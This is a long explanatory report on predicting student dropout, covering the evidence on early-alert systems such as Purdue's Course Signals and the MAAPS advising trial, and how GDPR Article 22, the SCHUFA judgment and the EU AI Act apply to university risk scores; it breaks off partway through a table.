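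In July 2012, Pistilli, Arnold and Bethune of Purdue reported in EDUCAUSE Review that after four years the university had retained 87% of students who took at least one Signals course and 69% of those who took none. The next year Purdue announced a 21% improvement for students who took two Signals courses. The blogger Mike Caulfield noted that Purdue called two "the magic number" in its press release (*Why the Course Signals math does not add up*, 2013).

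Caulfield suspected that Purdue had reversed cause and effect. A student who leaves in January has had one semester to take a Signals course, while a student who stays for four years has had eight. Students who stay longer will therefore take more Signals courses even if the software does nothing.

An invented example shows how large this error can be. Suppose 1,000 students start university and Signals has no effect. In each semester, a random fifth of students take a Signals course. After the first semester 100 students leave, and the other 900 finish the year and return for the next year.

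| Signals courses in the first year | Left | Returned | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 576 | 87.8% |
| One | 20 | 288 | 93.5% |
| Two | 0 | 36 | 100% |

Taking two courses appears to guarantee success because nobody who left after one semester had time to take two. A fair analysis would use only students who finished the first year and measure how many started the second. In the example, all 900 did, so the apparent benefit disappears.

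Alfred Essa, who worked at the publisher McGraw-Hill, ran a fuller simulation in which students received chocolates instead of taking Signals courses. e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless* reports that students with more chocolates had higher retention only because they had been enrolled longer and so had more time to receive them.

Purdue's own figures also fitted Caulfield's explanation better than the university's. In *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About* (2013), he pointed out that students who took one Signals course had much higher retention early in the programme, but showed no improvement once it had expanded. If the software had been improving retention, the effect should not have disappeared as more courses adopted it. In the example, if four-fifths of students take a Signals course each semester instead of one-fifth, retention among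 students with exactly one falls from 93.5% to 78.3%, well below the 90% average for all students. Taking exactly one course changes from a sign of staying to a sign of leaving early, because most students who stay now take two.

Pistilli defended the work as "just a straightforward analysis of retention rates" and said more research was needed, in remarks reproduced on downes.ca. The problem was that such a simple analysis could not support the claim. Feldstein (2014), in *NPR and Missed (Course) Signals*, reported that the American broadcaster NPR was still repeating the claim after it had been criticised, saying that Signals raised the chance of staying another year from 83% to 97%.

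The evidence that Signals improved grades is better, although Purdue's first evidence was weak. The university compared Signals courses with the same courses in an earlier semester, and in statistics the share of students with an A or B rose from 30% to 57%. But later classes might have done better even without Signals. Hapgood's *Course Signals and analytics* (2012) reports that two-year retention among students who took no Signals courses rose from 73% for the 2007 entrants to 82% for the 2009 entrants.

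Main and Griffith (2019), in *From SIGNALS to success*, addressed this with a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in results where instructors adopted the software with the change elsewhere over the same period. From about 25,000 course records, they found that Signals improved the grades of lower-achieving students and made failing less likely. Signals may well have helped students pass those courses, but that doesn't show it kept them at university. Students also leave because of money or family trouble, and they may have taken study time away from their other courses, as Caulfield suggested.

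### The advising trial at Georgia State and ten other universities

Random assignment avoids Purdue's error, because the groups are alike at the start and nobody joins the treatment group by staying longer. The largest randomised trial of advising with early alerts is Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), which began at 11 American public universities in autumn 2016. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports six-year results for 10,037 students, all from low-income families or the first in their family to attend college.

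Students in the treatment group had a dedicated adviser in addition to the university's usual advising. Most of these advisers started with 150 students or fewer, far below the normal load. They drew up degree plans with students, followed alerts that came partly from a predictive system, and contacted students without waiting to be asked. The trial therefore tested several measures together, only one of which was a risk score.

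In both groups, 70% of students graduated within six years. With about 5,000 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly two percentage points either way, so the trial rules out a large average benefit from the package as these universities delivered it. The share who had either graduated or were still enrolled was 76% with the extra advising and 77% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

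Universities often delivered the programme poorly. A few had no working alert system for the first half of the programme, and elsewhere advisers had to search the data for students in trouble. At four universities, between a third and a half of the treatment group had not met their new adviser in person by the end of the second year. Many students preferred their existing adviser or did not understand what the new one was for. Some universities responded by blocking students' course registration until they came to a meeting.

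Georgia State University, which led the project, had better results. There, 68% of the treatment group graduated, compared with 61% of the control group. It already had a central advising office, so the new adviser could be a student's only adviser. Rossman and colleagues also credit its better alert tools and the length of the programme, which lasted three years at the other ten universities. (They write in one place that Georgia State continued for six years, and in another that it stopped in spring 2020.)

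This success calls for some caution. The evaluators looked at two outcomes at each of 11 universities and counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.10. If the programme had no effect anywhere, 22 comparisons would still produce about two significant results on average. They found two, the gain at Georgia State and a loss at the University of California, Riverside, where 80% of the treatment group had graduated or were still enrolled, compared with 85% of the control group. The evidence from Georgia State is stronger (p = 0.018, against 0.060 at Riverside), and its treatment group was also ahead in grades and credits after four years. The benefit there is probably real, but the seven-point gain is a poor forecast of what another university would achieve by copying the programme.

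Almost all the gain at Georgia State came from Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% with the extra advising and 55% without it. For other students, the rates were 69% and 68%. Rossman and colleagues suggest that Black students may have gained more partly because they received more interventions, an average of 47 compared with 42. But five extra interventions seem too few to explain much of the difference.

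The trial cannot show how much the risk score contributed. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied the records of 5,269 meetings between Georgia State's advisers and the treatment group. Advisers, but not students, saw a risk level in commercial software, which a later section covers. The researchers tested whether students who had similar administrative records but received different advice went on to have different results. If they did, that would suggest advisers were using facts missing from those administrative records.

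By this test, about two in three interventions plausibly relied on such knowledge. Advisers' notes mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances, which an adviser learns by talking to a student. Schechtman and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient, because the pattern could have other causes. They also had no access to the risk levels that advisers had seen at the time. Without those, nobody can work out when advisers followed the score or whether following it worked better than ignoring it.

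Early results from trials like this can also mislead. The University Innovation Alliance, the group of universities that ran MAAPS, reports on its *Proactive Advising* page that results as of autumn 2019 were positive at five campuses and statistically significant at three. By the sixth year, only Georgia State had a significant benefit on either main outcome.

### Recent trials of calls and messages

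Two British trials tested what a university should do after it flags a student. TASO, a centre that funds research on student outcomes, commissioned them from Nottingham Trent University and Sheffield Hallam University. TASO's *Using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* reports that both universities randomly assigned flagged students to receive either an email about available support or the same email and a phone call.

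Wonkhe's *Learning analytics are a part of the what works toolkit* reports that the call made almost no difference to how much students engaged with their studies afterwards. This finding is useful to a university deciding whether to spend staff hours on calls. But the universities contacted both groups, so the trials cannot show whether contact is better than no contact. They also measured engagement rather than whether students stayed at university.

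In March 2026, TASO published trials at the University of East Anglia, Northumbria University and the University of Staffordshire. These universities used engagement data to find students who might have poor wellbeing, then sent automatic messages pointing them to support services. At Staffordshire, the control group had the same app but received no notification (TASO, 2026), so this design does compare contacting students with not contacting them.

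Wonkhe's article on the reports has the headline *Nudge emails don't work but humans do*. The claim about humans comes from a separate evaluation of gym and art sessions at one university and one-to-one coaching at another, not from a direct comparison of messages and people. The trials also concerned wellbeing, not dropout. They still give universities reason to doubt that an automatic message can do an adviser's job at lower cost.

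In 2024, an Australian university ran a trial of support for second- and third-year commerce students at academic risk. *Academically at risk BCom students Post trial review* (Ho and colleagues, 2026) treats the trial as unsuccessful and covers unusable data and gaps in the university's processes. A university can't learn whether support works from a trial with unusable data, whereas the Amsterdam team measured the effect and did not find one.

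Studies without random assignment tend to be more encouraging. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025), also a non-randomised evaluation of AI-guided support, cites a study of an early-alert programme that matched students who received help with similar students who did not, and found short-term gains. Matching can account only for differences that appear in the records. If students who answer an adviser's call are also more determined to stay, they will do better than their matches whether or not the call helped.

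### Whether a score directs help better than a simpler rule

Even if the help works, a university may not need individual risk scores, because a simpler rule might choose equally suitable students. The best evidence on this comes from schools in Wisconsin. The state's Dropout Early Warning System estimates each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time from more than 40 facts about the pupil, school and district. Staff see the score and a label of low, moderate or high risk.

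*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 pupils who received risk scores in eighth grade, at about age 13 or 14. The model ranked them well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk.

To find out whether the label helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The state labelled pupils high risk if their score, after a small upward adjustment for error, was below 0.785. Pupils at 0.784 and 0.786 are nearly identical, but only those at 0.784 get the high-risk label and priority for help. If pupils just below the cut-off graduate more often than those just above it, the label is probably the reason.

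The high-risk label raised graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2-point fall to an 11.6-point rise, so the effect may be large or there may be none. The estimate applies only to pupils near the cut-off and is weak evidence about those at the greatest risk. It may also understate the effect of the whole system, because a counsellor who reads the scores and ignores the labels would treat pupils just above and just below the cut-off alike.

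Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models, one with all the data and one with only facts about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. They used each model to select the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk. Of the pupils selected with the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those selected with the school-level model. The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters, because if help adds five percentage points to any pupil's chance of graduating, helping 4,400 pupils produces 220 more graduates with either list.

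This argument depends on help adding the same amount for both groups. Help might instead prevent one in ten failures to graduate. The full model's list contains 1,716 pupils who would fail to graduate without help, and the school-level list contains 1,408, so help would then produce about 172 more graduates with the first list and 141 with the second. The individual scores would be worth having in that case, though a school-level rule would still provide about four-fifths of the benefit without using any pupil's grades or attendance. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The school-level rule also misses struggling pupils in successful schools, as Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge.

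The Wisconsin rule does not apply to universities. It works in Wisconsin because poverty and dropout are concentrated in certain districts, with five schools accounting for a tenth of the state's dropouts. The researchers warn against assuming the same of New York City. Students at one university share a campus and have all met its admission requirements.

After the first term at Irvine, university grades were by far the strongest predictor of dropout, so a rule to call everyone with a low first-term average might find many of the same students as a model with 39 predictors. TASO's *Randomised controlled trials to evaluate wellbeing interventions prompted by analytics* describes a similar comparison in Northumbria's wellbeing trial, between engagement data and an established questionnaire as ways to find students who needed support.

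A university can test its own score against a rule by studying the students whom only one of them selects. Suppose each selects 1,000 students, and 700 are on both lists. Those 700 get a call either way, so the choice affects only the 300 whom the score alone selects and the 300 whom the rule alone selects. The university could call a random half of each group and see in which group the calls keep more students enrolled. With groups this small, it would probably have to combine several years of results.

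### Measuring the benefit that justifies using the data

Universities usually justify risk scores by saying that the scores will help students. A university that cites fewer dropouts as the benefit should measure dropout, both as good practice and because European data-protection law requires the use of personal data to be proportionate to its purpose. Neither an AUC of 0.9 nor a count of messages sent is evidence that fewer students dropped out.

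If a university monitors only accuracy, a successful system can appear to be failing. In the first section's example, the higher threshold flags 1,750 students, of whom 900 would leave without help, so precision is 51%. If advisers persuade 180 of those 900 to stay, only 720 flagged students leave and measured precision falls to 41%. An analyst who did not know that advisers had called these students might conclude that the model had got worse.

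Before the system starts, the university should choose the outcome to measure, the date on which to measure it and the smallest improvement that would justify the cost and the intrusion. Otherwise, as the evaluations of Course Signals and MAAPS suggest, it will be tempted to publicise whichever early figure looks best. It should also keep the scores that staff saw, the threshold in use and a record of who received help. These records would have answered some of the questions about Georgia State.

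*Stabilising Learner Trajectories* attributes the shortage of large trials to ethical and practical obstacles. The usual ethical objection is that a control group goes without help. But if advisers can call only 500 of 1,000 flagged students, 500 will go without a call anyway, and choosing them by lottery does no extra harm unless staff have a better way to choose. Staff can first call any students they think are in urgent need, then hold the lottery among the rest. A university that refuses any lottery but uses a fixed threshold can still compare students just above and just below it, as the Wisconsin researchers did, if enough students fall near it.

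The university should also decide in advance what result would make it stop. If a trial large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit finds none, the university can change the help, or withdraw the scores from staff and still use totals for planning.

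## When a score counts as a decision: the SCHUFA judgment and EU data-protection law

In the European Union, the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that its credit scores fell outside this rule because they only informed decisions that others made later. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument in December 2023. A university might make much the same argument about its risk scores, which inform an adviser or committee who decides later.

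### The three conditions in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to be free of decisions made solely by automated means, such as profiling, when a decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The article therefore applies only if there is a decision, automated processing alone produces it, and its effect is legal or similarly significant. Britain has replaced its own version of Article 22, which a later section covers.

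The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, in the preamble, says a decision can include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A decision does not require a formal ruling, so if a flag blocks a student's enrolment, the block is a decision even if the student never gets a letter.

A university cannot avoid the second condition by having an employee click "confirm". Guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a Dutch court that took a similar view of Uber, whose systems had flagged four drivers for suspected fraud before the company deactivated their accounts. The court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four.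 Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. A university in Uber's position would need records of what its reviewers saw and how often they overruled a flag.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by ending a grant a student is entitled to. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. Under the 2018 guidelines, it depends on how much the decision affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. The guidelines give university admission as an example of a decision that can qualify.

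### The exceptions and their safeguards

Although Article 22 describes a right, the Court treats it as a prohibition, so a decision can be unlawful even if the person never objects. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

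Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same rights. It must also require sound statistical methods, and measures to correct errors and prevent discrimination.

Even then, the decision may not use data on ethnicity or health, among other sensitive matters, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. This would affect a model like Irvine's, which used ethnicity as a predictor. Under Recital 71, these decisions also should not concern a child, so a university that admits 17-year-olds should be especially careful with those students.

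### How the Court reasoned in SCHUFA

SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she said were wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data-protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU court.

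In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU considered the three conditions in turn. It held that "decision" was broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness, and that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the effect condition, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers with insufficient scores a loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

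According to a 2023 analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, it was less clear that the score could count as a decision than that the other conditions were met, and the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The legal status of a score can therefore depend on what its recipients do with it. If lenders had treated SCHUFA's score as one minor fact among many, the same calculation might not have been a decision.

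The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it had decided nothing. The bank might have to explain the refusal, but usually could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judgment did not ban credit scoring, because one of the exceptions might apply. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided one. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulated how scores were used but not how they were produced. The Court of Justice of the EU added that a national law authorising automated decisions must still comply with the rest of the GDPR, including its general principles and its lawful grounds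 for processing data. A government that wanted universities to act automatically on dropout scores would face the same limits.

### The right to an explanation

In a second credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU settled how much an organisation must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", yet the information it gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

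The Court held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied, including which of their personal data it used. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible enough for the person to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but the organisation must still give an explanation when its model is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

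Suppose, for example, that a model starts at 0.5, subtracts 0.6 for each course passed and adds 0.8 if the student paid fees late. It converts the total, *x*, into a risk score of 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), and the university flags scores above 0.3. A student who passed two courses and paid late has a total of 0.1 and a score of 0.52. The university could explain the flag by telling her that passing four courses would have avoided it (a score of 0.25), but that passing three (0.38) or paying on time (0.33) alone would not. Sending her the formula instead would not be an adequate explanation.

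This explains why the model flagged her, but it relies on correlations, as the Catalan university's grade goals do, so it is not advice on how to stay at university.

A company has no general right to refuse to explain a score on the grounds of trade secrecy. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests in that case. The Court found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access to information in order to protect trade secrets. A university that buys scores from a vendor should therefore make sure its contract entitles it to enough information to explain them.

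The right to an explanation applies to decisions covered by Article 22, but students can ask for a copy of their personal data, including risk scores, whether or not Article 22 applies. For example, a student who gets a call from an adviser can ask to see her score even if the call was not an automated decision.

### One dropout score at the five levels

Both judgments are about credit, but their tests can be applied to the levels of use in the first section.

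| Level of use | Decision about an individual? | Solely automated? | Legal or similarly significant effect? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of past records | No | Not relevant | Not relevant | No |
| Planning for groups | No | Not relevant | Not relevant | No |
| Score shown to staff | Usually | Depends on how staff use the score | Depends on what they do | Sometimes |
| Automatic message | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
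| Automatic consequence | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the student loses funding or a place | Yes, if the effect is serious |

The first two levels involve no decision about a particular student. If a dean hires tutors because the model predicts that 300 students will leave, the dean has not decided anything about any one of them.

Showing a score to staff is harder to classify. If an adviser calls every flagged student, the score determines who gets a call, but a call seldom affects a student significantly. A scholarship committee using the same flags might withdraw grants from 392 of 400 flagged students. That would resemble the banks' practice in SCHUFA, where a bad score nearly always led the bank to refuse a loan.

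The committee might have reached the same results from the files alone, so a high rate of agreement with the score does not prove that the score determined them. The university could test this on 400 old files, hiding the flag on a random half. If the committee would withdraw 196 of 200 grants when it sees the flag and only 90 of 200 when it doesn't, the flag accounts for more than half of the 196 withdrawals.

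With automatic messages, software alone decides whom to contact, so the question is how much the message affects the student. An email about free tutoring is unlikely to affect the student enough to qualify. An email that says the university expects the student to fail and suggests a transfer might well change what the student decides to do.

Automatic withdrawal of a grant meets all three conditions, and the exceptions are of little help to a university. Even if a student has a contract with the university, it is hard to call automation necessary when staff could review the cases. Consent is a weak basis if students risk losing the money by refusing. Unless national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, the university should have a person properly decide each case.

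### Where the comparison with credit scoring is disputed

Credit scores and dropout scores both use the past behaviour of similar people to predict what one person will do. But SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, whereas a university may never share its dropout scores. Even when a vendor runs the software, the university is normally still the controller.

This could matter because the Court linked the gap in protection to the fact that three parties were involved. A university that produces the score and also makes the final decision can explain both, so there may be no gap to close. On this narrow reading, only the final decision counts under Article 22, but on a broader reading the score can count too, because the Court had already found it to be a decision based on the wording of Article 22 and the score's effect on the person. For a student who loses a grant, that effect is the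 same whether the score came from another office of the university or from an outside company.

The two readings usually lead to the same result. If the finance office confirms every flag without looking at the file, its own decision is solely automated. The readings differ when an officer has the time, information and authority to disagree with a flag but almost never does. The narrow reading would probably treat that as a human decision, while the broad one would treat the score as decisive. The broad reading better fits the Court's concern with real effects, and a university that withdraws funding or places would be wise to plan for it.

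The consequences of the score also differ. OQ was refused a loan, whereas a flagged student usually gets an offer of help that they can ignore. But Article 22 is about a decision's effects, however good the university's intentions. If the help is a large cash grant, the decision may significantly affect the students who are *not* flagged. Compulsory help can also have a serious effect. Some universities in the MAAPS trial blocked course registration until students met their adviser, and a flag that triggered such a block could leave a student without a place on a required course.

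### Lawful grounds and the weakness of consent

Even when Article 22 does not apply, the university must comply with the rest of the GDPR. It needs at least one of the lawful grounds in Article 6, and the three most relevant to dropout models are public task, legitimate interests and consent.

A public university will usually rely on its public task as the legal basis for processing student data. The task must have a basis in EU or national law, and the processing must be necessary for it. A general duty to maintain the quality of degrees supports a study of failure rates more clearly than a list of named students at risk. The necessity requirement also makes the previous section's comparison with simpler rules legally relevant. If calling everyone with low first-term grades keeps as many students enrolled as a predictive model would, the university will find it harder to justify processing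 dozens of other facts about each student.

A private university can rely on legitimate interests unless students' interests and rights outweigh the university's. Public authorities cannot use this legal basis for their official tasks.

Consent is valid only if students give it freely and can withdraw it. Under Recital 43, a controller should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if the controller is a public authority. A student may feel unable to refuse a university that awards their grades and pays their bursary.

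Consent is only one of the legal grounds for processing personal data in Article 6 of the GDPR, so Karunaratne (2021) goes too far in arguing, in *For Learning Analytics to Be Sustainable under GDPR*, that universities must have students' explicit consent before any processing. Explicit consent matters more when a university uses sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, because it is one of the further justifications that Article 9 accepts for using such data.

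University practice also differs from Karunaratne's view. The Circle U. white paper *Legal and Ethical Aspects of Using Learning Analytics* (2022), by staff from universities in Aarhus, Belgrade, London, Oslo and Pisa, says that universities typically inform students at admission about how they will use student data, but do not ask for consent. They do need specific consent for survey data. The universities that had worked with online behavioural data agreed not to track attendance through Wi-Fi logins, but disagreed about using data from course websites in predictive models.

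### Reusing records for research and then for intervention

Universities collect grades to award degrees. Under the principle of purpose limitation, they may use those grades for another purpose only if it is compatible with the original one, the student consents, or a suitable law permits it. To judge compatibility, the university considers how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for students, and the safeguards in place.

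A study of past student records fits well within the GDPR's rules for research and statistics. Under these rules, research and statistics count as compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected if the university applies the safeguards in Article 89. The university must use no more data than the study needs, replace names with codes where the study allows it, and use data that do not identify anyone if such data are sufficient. National law can also limit some of students' rights where those rights would seriously impair the research.

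Acting on individual students is different from studying past records. Under Recital 162 of the GDPR, neither the personal data used for statistics nor the results should be used to support decisions about "any particular natural person". Under Recital 159, the GDPR's general rules apply when research findings, particularly in health, lead to further measures in the interest of the person studied. Neither recital is binding.

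Suppose an analyst trains a model on the records of students who left years ago, and an adviser then uses it to choose which current students to call. The model now supports decisions about particular people, even though they are not the people whose records trained it. The university should not assume that the statistical exception still covers the project. It needs to assess the use on current students separately, including its legal basis and whether it is compatible with the original purpose.

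### Notice and the right to object

The university must tell students why it uses their data, on what lawful ground, and who receives the data. It must also tell them before it uses the data for a new purpose. Circle U. describes a typical notice, which tells new students that the university will use their data for statistics to improve the quality of their degree programme. A student who had read that notice would not expect a call from an adviser who has seen their risk score.

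The white paper raises the question of whether telling students once is enough. It also notes that a more detailed notice leaves the university less freedom to use the data later. This is a drawback for administrators, but purpose limitation is meant to restrict later use.

Under Article 21, students can object to profiling for reasons related to their particular situation when the university relies on public task or legitimate interests as its legal basis. For example, a student who studies offline while caring for a parent might object to a score that treats few logins as a warning sign. The university must then stop calculating the score, not just take the student off the call list, unless it has compelling grounds that override the student's interests. Students who consented to the profiling can withdraw their consent without giving a reason.

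The right to object is narrower for research and statistics. A university may continue such work despite an objection if the work is necessary for a task in the public interest.

### The data-protection impact assessment

A controller must carry out an impact assessment before starting any processing likely to create a high risk for people. Article 35 expressly requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike Article 22, this rule is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a scholarship committee that reviews every case carefully may avoid Article 22 and still need an impact assessment.

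Many early-warning systems will need a data-protection impact assessment even if their consequences for students are relatively mild. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2017, a system that meets two of nine criteria for high risk usually needs an assessment. The criteria include scoring people, processing data on a large scale, combining datasets and using data about people in a weak position relative to the organisation that controls the data. A dropout model that scores every student from grades, finances and online activity could easily meet several of these.

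The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to students and set out measures to reduce them. The university must consult its data-protection officer, if it has one, and seek students' views where appropriate. If a high risk remains, the university must consult the data-protection authority before the processing starts.

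An assessment written for phoning students does not cover withdrawing grants, even if the model and threshold stay the same. The university has to revisit the assessment before the finance office starts using the flags. The EU AI Act imposes separate duties on some of these systems.

### The proposed change to Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as two proposals. The AI proposal is already law, but the one that would amend the GDPR is not.

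The Commission wants to recast Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, and to relax the contract exception. At present, an equally effective human alternative can count against a claim that automation is necessary. Under the proposal, Turki reports, such an alternative would no longer be enough to defeat that claim. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied this change to the Uber case and concluded that it would have strengthened the company's position. A university with student contracts could make a similar argument about automatic enrolment decisions, but it would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract.

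Member states resisted part of this. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the structural changes to Article 22 from an early Council draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). An April explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but moves the looser test into a recital. Under that test, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Universities could still cite the recital in court.

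The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and Parliament should agree its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The institutions can start negotiating a final text only after that (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). As of December 2026, Article 22 is unchanged.

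The Council's position could also affect the lawful grounds for using a dropout model. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (October 2026) that the position would automatically presume an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company processes personal data in the context of AI. Public universities would probably gain little from this, because a May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the duty to choose the most appropriate lawful ground and gave public task as the example for public authorities. Under the same draft, calling work research would not be enough to qualify for the research rules, so a university could not rely on that label for an internal project to decide which students to call.

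## Which student-risk systems the EU AI Act covers

The GDPR governs what a university does with students' data, and the EU's AI Act adds rules for the software. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for those it classes as high-risk, and places few requirements on most others. High-risk systems are allowed, but the organisations that build and use them must control the risks and document how they do so.

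Dropout prediction is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses in education, and the education chapter of the European Commission's draft guidelines has no example of it. A university therefore has to classify its system by comparing it with similar cases. The classification depends on how the university uses the score. A score that an adviser uses to decide whom to call is probably not high-risk, but the same score is high-risk if the university uses it to place students in courses.

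### The four education uses on the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Point 3, on education and vocational training, covers AI systems for:

- (a) deciding who gets access or admission to an institution, or assigning people to one;
- (b) evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
- (c) assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to enter;
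- (d) monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

The list applies to public and private institutions, including online ones, at every level. It is exhaustive, but the Commission must review it every year and can add uses under certain conditions, so it could add dropout prediction later.

The software must also be an AI system, which the Act defines as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions. A random forest trained on past students fits this definition. A rule that staff wrote by hand, such as phoning every student whose first-term average is below a set mark, generally does not. It is less clear whether logistic regression fits, because Commission guidelines exclude some very simple statistical predictors. A university that finds a simple handwritten rule works as well as its model may therefore avoid the Act by using the rule instead,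 although the GDPR would still apply.

### Why a human reviewer does not change the class

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give the most detailed official reading of the list. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation ran until 23 June, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026, so the draft's examples may still change.

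A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A university that builds a model for its own use is both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

In paragraph 70 of the draft, the European Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list. A scholarship committee that reads every file and often overrules the score might fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the system advising it could still be high-risk.

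Vague marketing can also put a system in the high-risk class. If a vendor advertises a risk score for "every decision about a student" but excludes admissions and placement in its terms of service, the European Commission would not accept the exclusion, because the advertising promotes the uses that the terms rule out. A university that bought this product only to plan phone calls would apparently still be using a high-risk system, so it should check the advertising as carefully as the contract.

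### Assessment, placement and scholarships in the draft guidelines

For point 3(b), the draft distinguishes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which gives students feedback as they learn. Under paragraphs 222 to 224, only systems that contribute to a final result are high-risk. The European Commission excludes tutoring programs from the high-risk class, along with learning-analytics platforms that track students' engagement and progress and inform teachers.

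Whether a system is high-risk can depend on how people use its output. In one of the draft's examples, a learning assistant reports on a student's strengths and weaknesses after each unit. The assistant supports learning, but it is high-risk because the teacher also uses the reports to decide grades at the end of the period.

A court might find the Commission's draft reading of point 3(b) too narrow, because the Act expressly includes cases where learning outcomes steer a student's learning, as they do when a tutoring program adjusts its exercises. In the Commission's favour, its reading concentrates the duties on decisions that can change a student's education or career, whereas a broad reading could make an ordinary practice quiz high-risk.

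The dispute matters less for dropout scores, because the chance that a student will leave is not an evaluation of what the student has learned. A prediction that a student will fail a particular course, like the one from the Catalan online university described earlier, comes closer to being one.

Point 3(c) covers progression and placement, including systems that assess whether a student should move up a year or which course level suits a new student (paragraphs 226 to 229). The European Commission acknowledges that teachers can reject such recommendations, but classes the systems as high-risk because misclassifying a student could harm their opportunities for years.

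The draft gives "access" in point 3(a) a broad meaning that includes entry to a specific course or programme within an institution. One of its examples is software that uses a person's income, expenses and family size to decide whether they are eligible for a scholarship, on the reasoning that financial help can determine whether someone is able to study at all.

### One dropout score under five uses

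Suppose a model gives a first-year engineering student a risk score of 0.62, calculated from grades, logins and late fee payments. The university could use this score in at least five ways.

| Use of the score | Closest use on the list | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Trend report on dropout | None | Not high-risk |
| Dashboard that helps advisers choose whom to call | (b) Learning outcomes | Probably not high-risk |
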